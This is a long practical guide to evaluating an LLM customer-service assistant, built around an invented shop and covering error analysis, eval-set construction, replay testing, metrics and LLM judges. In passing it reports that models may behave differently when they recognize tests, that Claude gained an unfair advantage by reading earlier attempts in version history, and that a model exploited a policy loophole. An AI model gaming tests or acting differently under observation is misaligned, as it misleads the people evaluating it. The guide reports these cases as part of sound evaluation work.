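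Husain and Shankar advise teams to start by exploring broadly and use targeted methods more as they learn what to look for. They also advise keeping some random traces in every batch. Targeted searches are still the best way to collect examples of a rare failure. To find double refunds, the shop should search for conversations with two refund calls for the same order, since it could read random traces for months without seeing one.

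But a targeted sample alone can't give the overall failure rate, because the team chose the traces for reasons related to failure. Suppose a classifier flags 5% of the shop's conversations and 60% of those turn out to be failures. To work out the overall rate, the team also has to read some of the other 95%. If 10% of the unflagged conversations are failures, the overall rate is 12.5% (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.10), and about three quarters of all failures are in conversations the classifier didn't flag.

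Choosing traces for variety causes a milder version of this problem. The shop took half of its 100 traces from refunds and cancellations, which make up 20% of its conversations. Of those 50 traces, 30 failed, compared with 8 of the other 50. The sample's failure rate is therefore 38%, but weighting each group by its real share gives about 25% (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.16). The team can make this correction only because it knows the shares and chose at random within each group.

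### How standards change during reading

The advice so far assumes that the reader can recognize a failure. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) found that people often work out what they want while grading. The researchers had built EvalGen, a tool that uses a model to suggest criteria for good outputs and write several possible checks for each, either in code or as prompts for an LLM judge. The user gives outputs a thumbs up or down, and EvalGen keeps the checks that agree best with those grades.

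Nine practitioners who had built on language models tried EvalGen over Zoom for up to 40 minutes each, thinking aloud. The researchers gave them 100 tweets, with up to three well-known people or other entities that GPT-3.5 Turbo had extracted from each. Six participants began by asking the tool for criteria, one wrote a criterion and then asked for more, and two graded some outputs first. Both found grading first very useful, and some of the others wished they had done the same. One participant said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before starting.

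The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they had to grade some outputs before they could work out their criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and saw two forms of it. Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two, for instance, had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. One of these two mentioned twice that they had marked an output as bad just to be consistent with earlier grades. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," said a participant who was unsure whether names taken from hashtags should count.

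A team doing error analysis may therefore label early and late conversations by different standards. The shop's reader might pass the first ten conversations in which the assistant asks for an order number twice, then decide by the fortieth conversation that this is a failure. Unless the reader regrades the first ten, the failure count will depend partly on the order of reading.

The study was small, and the participants were mostly grading outputs for a task someone else had given them. They had less reason to start with firm standards than a person who has spent years handling returns, so the study may exaggerate how much an expert's criteria would drift. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the model's outputs, much as teachers revise a grading rubric after seeing more students' work. But the researchers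 didn't run longer sessions to test this.

Later studies found similar changes in other settings. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study of chatbot development, reports that experts made their criteria more descriptive as they reviewed them, and found disagreements with an LLM judge when they compared its scores with the outputs. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) reports that people's ratings of research ideas shifted between two rounds. Both rounds included the same control ideas, so the researchers could estimate how far each person's standards had moved and subtract that shift. A product team can do the same by putting a few old traces into each new batch.

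However, a reader's grading standard can change without improving. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) confused correctness with depth, and relevance with agreement, despite being told the criteria. Regrading old traces will show that a reader's standard has changed, but the reader still has to explain why the new one is better.

*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) lists several tools for auditing LLM judges that still require users to state their criteria in advance. The paper presents an alternative, Attune, which derives scoring rules from the outputs.

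### One expert or several

Husain and Shankar think one expert with the final say, whom they call a "benevolent dictator", is enough for most small and medium-sized companies. A single expert works quickly, and the team avoids arguments about labels. They also advise against outsourcing the work, because an outside firm doesn't know the product and the team would lose what it learns from reading the outputs.

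The drawback of using one expert is that nobody catches that person's blind spots. The shop's returns specialist may know the policy perfectly but not notice that a reply would confuse a first-time customer. With one set of labels, the team also can't tell clear cases from close calls. Large companies that serve several countries or professions may need several labellers anyway.

If two people label, they should do it separately before discussing anything, so that the team can measure how much they agree. Suppose the shop's specialist and a colleague both judge the same 100 traces:

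| | Colleague: fail | Colleague: pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist: fail | 30 | 8 | 38 |
| Specialist: pass | 6 | 56 | 62 |
| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 |

They agree on 86 traces, but two people who labelled at random would also agree on some. Cohen's kappa, which *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* describes as the most commonly used measure of agreement between two raters, corrects for this:

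κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, here 0.86. Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given each person's overall share of fails. It equals 0.38 × 0.36 + 0.62 × 0.64, or about 0.53. Kappa is therefore 0.33 / 0.47, or about 0.70. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

When one label is rare, kappa can be low even though two people agree on most traces. Suppose each person marks five of the 100 traces for poor tone, and they agree on only two of them. They agree on 94 traces overall, because both passed 92, but kappa falls to about 0.37. Statisticians call this a paradox, and in the calculations in *High Agreement and High Prevalence* it began to show once one category made up more than 60% of cases. The low figure is still informative here, because the two people agreed on only two of the eight traces that either of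 them marked, so they don't share a definition of poor tone. It is therefore sensible to look at the full table as well as at kappa. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* also warns that kappa values can't be compared reliably across studies, which is a good reason not to adopt a pass mark from another project.

The disagreements are often more useful than the agreement score. The two labellers should identify the part of the definition behind each disagreement, write a rule or example that settles it, and relabel the affected traces. If they still disagree, the expert decides and records the reason. This takes time, and shared rules may hide a real difference of opinion that also exists among customers. A company that can't afford two full-time labellers could occasionally have a second person label thirty traces to check whether the specialist's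 standard makes sense to anyone else.

### What to leave to a model

Reading traces is slow, so teams would like a model to do it. Husain argues in *The Revenge of the Data Scientist* that models can't look at the data for a team, because people don't know what they want until they see outputs.

There is now evidence that models can do more of this than that argument suggests. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, built a system in which models do the open and axial coding themselves and stop when few new categories appear. On three sets of agent runs that human experts had already sorted, it found 74% to 91% of the experts' failure types. It also found some they had missed, such as announcing a change of plan and never carrying it out. However, another model judged whether the system's categories matched the experts', and the tasks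 had clear outcomes, such as buying the right product. Lu and colleagues leave conversations to future work and say people should treat the system's categories as hypotheses to review.

A shop assistant is a harder case because part of the work is deciding what success means, and agreement between models doesn't settle that. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) presents another system that builds failure categories without human labels, and acknowledges that agreement between models can't show that the categories match human judgment.

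Husain and Shankar now advise a compromise. A person first reads at least 30 traces and writes notes without any help. A model then groups the notes, searches the rest of the 100 traces for similar failures and suggests labels, and the person accepts or rejects each suggestion. The unaided reading comes first because early suggestions can bias the reader. This concern is reasonable, and *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026) raises a similar one about its own method. A researcher checked 60 passages per code because a model was applying several codes too often, and reading the model's explanations might have influenced the checking.

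Some researchers have had people analyse the failures first, and others have started with a model. For *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), experts developed the categories and refined them on 50 runs before a model labelled all 800. For *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), GPT-5.2 first described 1,000 errors, producing 415 initial codes. People reviewed every proposed change and did the final grouping. Neither study compared the two orders. Husain and Shankar's figure of 30 comes from their experience rather than an experiment.

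People also need to check every label the team will later use to test an LLM judge, since otherwise the team would be testing one model against another model's mistakes. At the shop, the specialist reads 30 traces without a model's help, and a model then flags 12 more possible missed handoffs among the other 70. The specialist rejects three. In one of those, the customer had asked for a human but then solved the problem without one, so the specialist decides whether the policy required a handoff and adds the answer to the definition.

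## Assembling an evaluation set

The invented shop now has a list of failure modes and a few dozen labelled conversations. These are the start of its evaluation set, the cases the team reruns whenever it changes the prompt, the search, the tools or the model. In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar advise covering every important workflow and known failure. Such sets often grow to 100 cases or more, but coverage matters more than size. The set also has to stay cheap enough to run often.

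Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, because early changes to a product tend to have effects large enough to show up in a small set. A team can find such tasks in its bug tracker, its support queue and the checks it already does by hand before a release.

A trace needs some work before it can serve as a test case. In one of the shop's traces, a customer asks twice for a person and gets a link to the FAQ. An engineer cuts the conversation off just before the bad reply and recreates the customer's order in a test copy of the order system. The returns specialist writes down that the assistant should transfer the customer to a person and pass on what the customer has already explained, and notes which policy rule requires this. The engineer then writes a response that meets these conditions, which Anthropic calls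 a reference solution, and runs the graders on it. If the response fails, the fault is in the test case or the graders.

The set also needs conversations that went well. If it contained only past failures, the team could fix handoffs, break ordinary refunds and still see its score go up.

### Four sources of cases

The shop's first full set has 100 cases from three sources. The team uses a fourth source, replayed conversations, to compare versions more broadly.

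| Source | Cases | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production traces | 45 | Real problems in customers' own words | Nothing about situations that haven't come up yet |
| Cases written by the specialist | 15 | Rare, expensive mistakes, such as refunding an order twice | Limited to what one person can imagine |
| Synthetic conversations | 40 | Combinations of circumstances that few customers have tried | Wording and proportions may be unrealistic |
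| Replayed conversations | Thousands, sampled again for each comparison | Changes nobody thought to test for | No reference answers, and the customer can't react |

Before launch, the team has only the specialist's cases and the synthetic ones. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) warns that hand-written and synthetic prompts can be narrow or unrepresentative, so the team should replace some of them with real conversations as those arrive.

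### Building synthetic conversations

A team that simply asks a model for test questions usually gets generic, repetitive ones. Husain and Shankar's method is to decide what should vary before a model writes anything. The team chooses dimensions, which are the ways in which requests differ, and picks the ones most likely to provoke failures it suspects. The shop is worried about handoffs and the returns window, so it chooses four:

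- **Request:** a refund, a cancellation or an answer about policy
- **Order:** not yet shipped, delivered 5 days ago or delivered 20 days ago
- **Item:** unopened, opened or faulty
- **Asks for a human:** no, directly or indirectly

One value from each dimension makes a tuple, such as (refund, delivered 20 days ago, faulty, indirectly). There are 81 possible tuples (3 × 3 × 3 × 3). A customer can't have opened or found a fault in an item that hasn't shipped, so the team removes 18 tuples and keeps 63.

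Husain and Shankar suggest writing the first 20 tuples by hand to get to know the problem. The team can then list every combination and filter out the impossible ones, as the shop did, which guarantees that unusual cases are included. It can also ask a model to propose tuples instead, which works better when most combinations make no sense, but the model tends to miss rare situations.

A model then turns each tuple into a customer's message, using a separate prompt. Keeping the two steps apart makes the phrasing less repetitive. The specialist adds the right outcome.

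| Tuple | Message | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Refund, delivered 5 days ago, unopened, no | "changed my mind about the headphones, still sealed. can i send them back" | The assistant starts the return |
| Refund, delivered 20 days ago, faulty, indirectly | "left ear has died already. is there anyone i can actually talk to" | It hands over to a human |
| Cancellation, not yet shipped, unopened, directly | "Cancel this morning's order please, and I want a person to confirm it" | It hands over to a human |
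| Policy question, delivered 20 days ago, opened, no | "how long do i have to return something ive opened" | It quotes the current policy |

None of these messages mentions a delivery date. The date belongs in the order record, so the engineer creates a matching order in the test system, where the assistant has to look up the date. The team runs all 63 messages through the complete assistant, and the specialist reads the traces just like real ones. The specialist keeps 40 messages, dropping those that no customer would write.

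Like a targeted sample of traces, these conversations can reveal a failure but can't show how common it is. Suppose the assistant misses half of the handoffs it should make. Two thirds of the synthetic customers ask for a human, so about 33% of the synthetic conversations contain a missed handoff. If only 16% of real customers ask for a human, only 8% of real conversations contain one. Reweighting could correct for that difference once the team knew what share of real customers ask for a human. It couldn't account for handoffs the assistant misses because real customers ask in ways that don't appear in the synthetic conversations.

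Some synthetic data is too unrealistic even for finding failures. Husain and Shankar warn against relying on it for specialized documents such as medical records, for languages with little written material online, and for groups of users whom models portray badly. They also warn against it when nobody on the team can tell whether an example is realistic. At the shop, the specialist can judge a complaint in English about headphones, but perhaps not one in Welsh.

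### Replaying real conversations

Ada, a company that makes customer service agents, tests changes on conversations its clients' users have already had. *Delta evaluation*, by Gurgu and Messikh, describes the system, which Ada built between November 2025 and April 2026. It samples recent conversations, preserving the mix of clients, languages and conversation types, and runs each one through both the current version of the agent (the baseline) and the changed version (the candidate).

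Most changes leave many replies effectively the same, so the system first sets aside the pairs that match. Code checks whether the two versions made the same tool calls and produced the same output. If the wording differs, a small, cheap model judges whether the meaning is the same. For any pair that these checks can't confidently match, a stronger model picks the better output, using the whole conversation, the tools and the prompts. A typical run replays thousands of conversations in tens of minutes. Ada's earlier options were a hand-built eval set, which took a lot of work to maintain, or an A/B test, which was slow and exposed real users to the change.

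The initial check can set aside pairs that really differ, and Gurgu and Messikh don't give its error rate. If it set aside 2,400 of 3,000 pairs and was wrong about 1% of them, 24 real differences would never reach the stronger judge. The stronger judge also mistakenly rated a baseline that gave up above a candidate that asked a necessary clarifying question, because its prompt rewarded confidence. The team found this by grouping the judge's explanations into themes, then adjusted the prompt.

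OpenAI uses a related method to test models for misbehaviour before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take a real conversation up to a certain point and have the new model write only the next response. Because the conversations come from real use, the researchers can estimate how often a problem will occur, which synthetic data doesn't allow. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, they tried this on four models in the GPT-5 series with about 1.3 million conversations, and can check each prediction against real traffic after release. Using real conversations also helps because models increasingly recognize artificial tests and may behave differently in them, according to OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation*.

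The main limit of any replay is that the recorded customer can't react to a new answer. Suppose the old assistant asked "Which item?" and the customer replied "The blue one." If the new version asks why the customer wants to return the item, that reply no longer makes sense. Regenerating only the next response avoids this mismatch, but the team can't see whether the new question would have led to a quicker refund or an angry customer. A second language model can play the customer instead, and Anthropic notes that tests of conversational agents often require this. The result then depends on how realistically the model plays the part. For example, a simulated customer may be more patient than a real one.

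The shop also has to keep replays away from its live tools, or the assistant will refund people a second time. An order that was on its way during the original conversation has probably arrived since, so the test system has to restore the order to its state at the time.

### Hard tasks and regression tests

Some cases test tasks the assistant can't do yet, such as returning items from two orders when the customer paid partly with a gift card. These belong in a capability set, where a low score is normal and gives the team something to work on. A regression set contains tasks the assistant already does well. It should pass these nearly every time, so a drop in the score probably means something has broken.

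Combining regression cases and hard cases into one score can hide serious problems. Suppose the shop's 100 cases include 80 regression cases, all passing, and 20 hard ones, of which 4 pass. The overall score is 84%. A new prompt gets 9 of the hard cases right but breaks 5 of the regression cases, and the score is still 84%. The video-editing company Descript avoids this by running separate suites for quality and regressions, according to Anthropic.

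Even a healthy regression set won't pass completely every time, because outputs vary. If each of the 80 cases passes 99% of the time, independently of the others, all of them will pass in only about 45% of runs. So the team should rerun a failed case a few times and read the traces before blaming the latest change.

Once the assistant passes a hard case reliably, the team can move it to the regression set and look for something harder. If the team doesn't add harder cases, it may overlook improvements. Qodo, a code review company, was at first unimpressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 because the company tested it on coding tasks to complete in one attempt, and the model's gains were on longer, more complex work. With a good capability set, the team can also quickly see what a new model can do that the old one couldn't.

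Husain and Shankar, however, advise retiring tests that always pass or running them less often, starting with expensive ones that use an LLM judge. That makes sense for a tone check that hasn't failed in months, but the shop should still run its cheap double-refund check after every change.

### Cases where the assistant should hold back

Suppose all of the shop's handoff cases involve customers who need a human. An assistant that hands every customer to a human would get a perfect score, and the team might end up with one by strengthening the prompt's handoff instructions each time a case failed. If the cases included 20 customers who need a human and 20 who don't, that assistant would score only 50%.

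Anthropic had this problem with web search in its Claude chatbot. Anthropic wanted Claude to search when a question needed current information, such as the weather, but to answer from what it already knew when asked who founded Apple. The team built tests for both kinds of question, and still needed many rounds of changes to the prompts and the tests to get the balance right.

The most useful cases are those where it's hard to tell whether the customer needs a human. A customer who asks for the weight of a kettle obviously doesn't, so that case is unlikely to reveal a mistake. The shop should include a customer who writes "the person who delivered this was rude, how do I return it?" and the customer from the earlier traces who asked for a human but then solved the problem alone.

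A set that is half handoffs doesn't reflect real traffic, so the team should report the two halves separately. The support manager learns much more from "missed 3 of 20 handoffs and made 5 unnecessary ones" than from "80% correct."

### Testing the product people use

Sending test messages directly to the rented model is often easier than running the whole assistant, but it leaves out the assistant's access to the shop's policies and orders, and the filters that check each reply before the customer sees it. The test can therefore miss failures in those parts, or count failures that they would have prevented.

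Outsiders who test chatbots have to make the same choice. Before the 2026 US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI services on questions about 63 close races. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or factually wrong, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or outdated about a third of the time, Microsoft's Copilot about a quarter of the time, and ChatGPT about a tenth of the time.

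Gardner doesn't say whether the testers used the public apps or the developer interfaces, and leaves the full methodology to a final report due in November. The choice could affect the results. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* says that deployed Claude models run with a system prompt and additional monitoring. If a test left out safeguards like these, its error rates might differ from what voters saw.

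Meta objected to one test for this reason in 2024. It told CBS News that the testers had used Llama 2, a model for developers, and that Meta AI, its consumer product, answered most of the same prompts by directing people to authoritative information. Outside testers may use a developer interface because it makes it easier to send thousands of questions. The shop has less reason to do this, because it owns the whole product and can test it with the same prompt, documents, tools and filters that customers get.

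### How a good set goes bad

An evaluation set can leave out whole groups of users. In the voting study, the services refused, returned an error or gave no answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. An English-only set would have missed this difference. Yan and colleagues suggest regularly comparing test inputs with live ones. They start with simple features such as length and formatting, then group messages by meaning to find new topics.

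Ambiguous cases add noise. Anthropic advises that two experts working separately should reach the same verdict on each case. In Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the instructions for some tasks required a script but didn't specify where to save it, while the tests checked one particular location. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found tasks that instructed agents to reach a stated score, though the grader required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them.

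A grader can also reject correct work. Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing research results, partly because the grader expected "96.124991…" and marked "96.12" as wrong. The score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed this and other problems, but Anthropic also ran the model in less restrictive software, so the fixes to the benchmark don't account for the whole gain. In another test, Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic counts this as a better solution for the customer, but a shop might not want an assistant that finds loopholes in its refund policy.

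Reference answers can be wrong if their sources are wrong. In October 2026, the firm Wedgewood Polls admitted to fabricating survey data. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) counted 869 AI answers that quoted the firm's polls. Most of these answers cited the polling tables of well-known websites, and a grader that checked only against those tables would have passed them.

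Leaked answers make a product look better than it is. Teams often put examples of good replies in the prompt, and the easiest place to find them is the evaluation set. If the shop's assistant would pass 80% of cases, and an engineer copies 20 of the 100 into the prompt with their answers, the score could rise to 84% without any benefit to new customers. Repeatedly rewriting the prompt against the same cases also inflates the score, but more slowly. Answers can also leak between runs. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading about earlier attempts in the project's version history. Each run should therefore start from a clean copy of the test environment, with no refunds left over from the previous run.

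Privacy rules may prevent a team from keeping its best cases. Husain and Shankar suggest first looking for customers who agree to share their conversations, then working with experts who are allowed to see the data, then removing personal details, and finally using synthetic data. Editing a trace can change its correct answer. If someone disguises a return by moving it from day 16 to day 10, a correct refusal becomes a mistake, so the shop should shift all the dates by the same amount.

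Finally, correct answers go out of date. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) points out that voting rules differ between states, and often between counties, and can change from one election to the next. The shop's policies can change too. If it extends its returns window from 14 days to 30 for Christmas, every case with a delivery 20 days ago may need a new answer. Recording the policy rule behind each case makes the affected ones easy to find. Scores on the updated set aren't comparable with earlier scores, so the team should run the previous version of the assistant on the updated set before deciding whether the latest version is better.

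## Choosing metrics when there is no single right answer

Each case in the invented shop's evaluation set comes with a note about what should happen. To score a run, the team also needs a rule for deciding whether a reply passes, and most customer questions have many acceptable replies. Before language models became common, researchers usually compared a system's output with a human-written reference text.

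### Comparing a reply with a reference

*Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), a survey, calls BLEU (2002) one of the first metrics of this type. BLEU measures precision, the share of the output's words and short phrases that also appear in the reference. ROUGE, which researchers use mainly for summaries, measures recall, the share of the reference's words and phrases that appear in the output.

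Suppose a customer wants to return an order 20 days after delivery, but the shop only accepts returns within 14 days. The specialist's reference reply is "Your order is not eligible for a refund because it arrived 20 days ago." The team scores two other replies against it. One is correct but reworded: "Sorry, we can't refund your order, as the 14-day returns window has closed." The other copies the reference but leaves out "not": "Your order is eligible for a refund because it arrived 20 days ago."

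| | Correct but reworded | "Not" removed |
|---|---|---|
| Words that appear in the reference | 3 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Two-word phrases | 1 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Three-word phrases | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Four-word phrases | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| BLEU | 0 | 0.79 |
| Reference words that appear in the reply (ROUGE-1) | 3 of 14 (21%) | 13 of 14 (93%) |

Standard BLEU multiplies the four shares, takes the fourth root, and lowers the result (here by about 7%) if the reply is shorter than the reference. The reply that wrongly promises a refund gets 0.79, while the correct but reworded reply gets zero. Writing more reference replies would raise the correct reply's score, but the wrong one would still score at least 0.79.

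*Towards Neural Language Evaluators* (2019) reports that simple versions of BLEU and ROUGE can give high scores to scrambled, unintelligible sentences. On a standard set of sentence pairs, BLEU's correlation with human ratings of similarity was 0.31 and ROUGE's was 0.47, compared with 0.92 for a neural model. According to *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021), BLEU nevertheless remained the usual metric in translation because it is easy to calculate in any language.

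Newer metrics largely solve the problem with rewording by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar lists. *BERTScore* (2019) introduced a metric that compares the embeddings of each word in its context, so a reply can get credit for "can't refund" when the reference has "not eligible for a refund."

Embedding similarity doesn't reliably distinguish a sentence from its negation. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested nine embedding models on the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity." Eight scored the negation as closer to the original than a real paraphrase was, and the ninth scored the two as equally close. Over a larger set of pairs that people considered nearly equivalent, the paraphrase was closer than the negation only 77% of the time.

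Training a model to pay more attention to negation may make it worse at other things. When Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023) did this in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, the model's average score on search tasks fell from 43.1 to 36.1. A likely reason is that a search should treat a sentence and its negation as close, while a grader has to treat them as opposites. For example, a customer who searches "Can I return opened headphones?" needs to see the policy passage that says they can't.

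In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar therefore advise most teams against grading outputs by similarity, but still recommend it for retrieval and for measuring diversity. For example, the shop can calculate the average similarity between its synthetic customer messages. If the average is high, the model that wrote them is probably repeating the same few complaints.

### What code can check

Vercel's *Agents are users, so your software needs evals* sorts tests by how many times they call a language model, and advises teams to use the cheapest kind that can catch the problem. The cheapest tests use only code and don't call a model. Code can check the structure of an output, such as whether a tool call contains a valid order number. It can also check the final state of a database, which is usually more informative. For example, Husain and Shankar describe testing an assistant that manages contacts.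 After asking it to add someone, the team queries the database to confirm that exactly one matching record exists.

At the shop, code can check that there is exactly one refund, for the right amount, on the right order. It should also compare the rest of the test database with a copy from before the run, because an assistant might refund the right order but also cancel a different one.

A state check has to compare the result with what the customer wanted. In Vercel's example, an agent orders a hot latte for someone who asked for an iced one. The order goes through and the logs look fine, so a check that only confirmed an order existed would pass it.

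Code is much less useful for checking wording. A check that searches replies for "14 days" will reject "two weeks" and accept "you have more than 14 days." For questions about policy, the specialist can instead list the facts a good reply must include, and a person or a model can check them one by one. The team can then record partial progress, such as four out of five facts. But a reply could include all five and also promise a free courier that doesn't exist, so the list also needs an item for claims that the policy doesn't support.

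Lists of specific criteria can make graders more consistent. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, first had models score answers on a few abstract qualities, and the correlation between judges was 0.35. The correlation rose to 0.82 when the judges used five to eight specific criteria for each question, written by a model and fixed before grading began. *OpenBioRQ* didn't measure agreement with human experts, so the judges may have become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

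### Pass or fail, or a scale

Some failures take judgment to detect, such as an unkind refusal or a missed hint that the customer wants to talk to a person. The specialist can read each conversation and mark it pass or fail on one question at a time. At a minute per conversation, 100 conversations take an hour and forty minutes, and the specialist has to repeat the work for every version the team compares.

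Husain and Shankar advise against a scale of 1 to 5, which many engineers prefer because it seems to record more information. They argue that people disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, choose the middle to avoid hard decisions, and have to rate more examples to see a difference between versions. With only two options, a person has to decide what counts as a failure.

Their point about sample size depends on how inconsistently people use the scale. If the quality of replies followed a bell curve and the specialist could rate each reply accurately, grading them pass or fail at the midpoint would discard information, and the team would need about 57% more replies to detect the same small improvement. A scale is therefore better if people use it well, but whether they do is disputed.

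*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the best evidence for binary labels. It replaced ratings with sets of yes/no questions, and agreement among 12 judge models rose by 0.45. However, it also made the criteria more specific, so the gain may have come from clearer questions rather than from having only two possible answers. In *OpenBioRQ*, agreement improved even though the judges could also choose "partial."

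Breaking a judgment into a checklist of yes/no questions doesn't always help. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) tried six ways of writing checklists with eight judge models. They used the checklists only for examples on which a judge's repeated verdicts were inconsistent. When the judges compared two replies, the checklists made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations. When the judges scored one reply at a time, the checklists made no significant difference in any combination.

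There is evidence for scales too. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models rate 150 items on three scales. Agreement between people and models, on a measure where 1 is perfect, was 0.853 on a scale of 0 to 5, 0.840 on 0 to 100 and 0.805 on 0 to 10. The researchers didn't test pass/fail labels, but their paper cites older studies in which people rated text more consistently on fine scales than on coarse or binary ones. The best scale depended on the task. For open-ended questions, which are the closest to a support assistant's work, agreement was highest on the 0 to 10 scale, at only 0.57.

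Binary labels don't eliminate disagreement either. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed about 61,000 judgments by 186 physicians, who had marked whether chatbot replies met specific medical criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They mostly agreed about clearly good or bad replies and disagreed more often about borderline ones. Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in labels.

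When a conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, the odds of disagreement were more than twice as high. Real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but a team can fix it. The shop should show its specialist the conversation alongside the order record and the policy that applied on the day.

The choice also depends on what the team is measuring. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) examined 19 medical papers that had people rate ChatGPT's answers on scales. Nine used the scales for factual matters such as correctness, and only four used them for users' perceptions, the appropriate use under the framework. Whether the assistant handed over a customer who needed a person is a factual matter, so the shop should label it pass or fail. To learn how annoyed customers felt, the shop can reasonably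 ask them for a number from 1 to 5.

### Choosing between two replies

A grader can compare two replies and pick the better one instead of scoring each separately. People and models can often detect small differences more easily when the replies are side by side. Suppose two versions of the assistant correctly refuse the same refund, and one explains the reason more clearly. Both would pass a binary check, but a comparison could show which version to keep.

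Small differences can also mislead a grader. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of replies, noted which one a judge model preferred, and rewrote the other to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. When the judges compared the replies side by side, they switched to the rewritten one in about 35% of cases. When they scored each reply separately, the ranking flipped in only 9%.

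The judges also avoided ties. On pairs that the researchers had designed to be equally good, the judges gave both replies the same score 85% to 93% of the time, but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a similar result with two small OpenAI models. The two replies' average scores differed by less than 0.4 points out of 10, yet the models picked winners, and often picked a different one when asked again.

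Both studies used small or fairly old models, so newer judges may do better. The stability of separate scores may also be misleading, because a judge that gives nearly every reply a 6 will rarely change its score. A team that uses comparisons should at least allow ties, show each pair in both orders, and treat a narrow win as weak evidence.

A preference also doesn't show that either reply is good enough. If both versions refuse a refund that the customer is owed, one will still win the comparison. The shop should therefore compare only replies that have passed its checks on facts and actions.

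A model can act as a judge and do any of these tasks that people do, including checking facts, grading pass or fail, rating, and comparing. Each verdict costs little, but the team has to check the judge against people's labels before relying on it. Anthropic recommends using a separate judge for each quality being measured and letting it answer "Unknown" when it doesn't have enough information.

### Combining several checks

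A team with a dozen checks is usually asked to summarize them in one number. Husain and Shankar suggest the pass-all rate, the share of cases that pass every check. They discourage complicated weighted scores because people feel good when the number rises from 3.2 to 3.7 but can't say what improved for users.

Suppose the shop tests a new prompt on 100 cases with four checks:

| Check | Old prompt passes | New prompt passes |
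|---|---|---|
| Reports truthfully whether an action succeeded | 95 | 85 |
| Quotes the right policy | 94 | 94 |
| Hands over when it should | 93 | 93 |
| Uses the right tone | 70 | 88 |
| Average | 88 | 90 |

The average rises by two points even though three times as many customers get false information about their refunds. The pass-all rate could rise as well. If no case fails more than one check, 52 cases pass every check with the old prompt and 60 with the new one. The pass-all rate falls whenever the team adds a check that some cases fail, even if the product hasn't changed.

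Husain and Shankar also suggest separate pass-all rates for failures that should block a release and failures the team can tolerate. If the shop's first three checks can block a release, the pass-all rate for those checks falls from 82% to 72%, again assuming the failures don't overlap, and the team doesn't release the new prompt. Someone still has to decide which failures belong in which group, but that decision is easier to explain to a manager than a weight of 0.35.

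Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts. In its view, an agent that identifies the customer's problem and verifies their identity but fails to issue the refund is meaningfully better than one that fails immediately. That difference matters to an engineer deciding what to fix next, but the customer gets no refund in either case. A shop can record each step during development and count only completed refunds when deciding whether to release the agent.

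### Grading the result or the route

When an assistant uses tools, a team can grade the steps it took or the result, meaning the state of the world when it finishes. Anthropic generally prefers to grade the result, because it finds that tests requiring tool calls in a particular order are often too rigid. Agents find valid approaches that the test's designers didn't expect. At the shop, an assistant that looks up the policy before it looks up the order shouldn't fail if the refund is correct.

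But some steps matter even when the result is right. An assistant that refunds the right amount to the right person without verifying their identity is still unsafe. Anthropic's example of a refund test checks both the result and the steps. Code checks that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed, that the agent called the identity check, and that the refund was no more than $100. A model then grades qualities such as empathy and whether the agent explained the outcome clearly. The shop can do the same, requiring only the steps it would insist on from a human employee.

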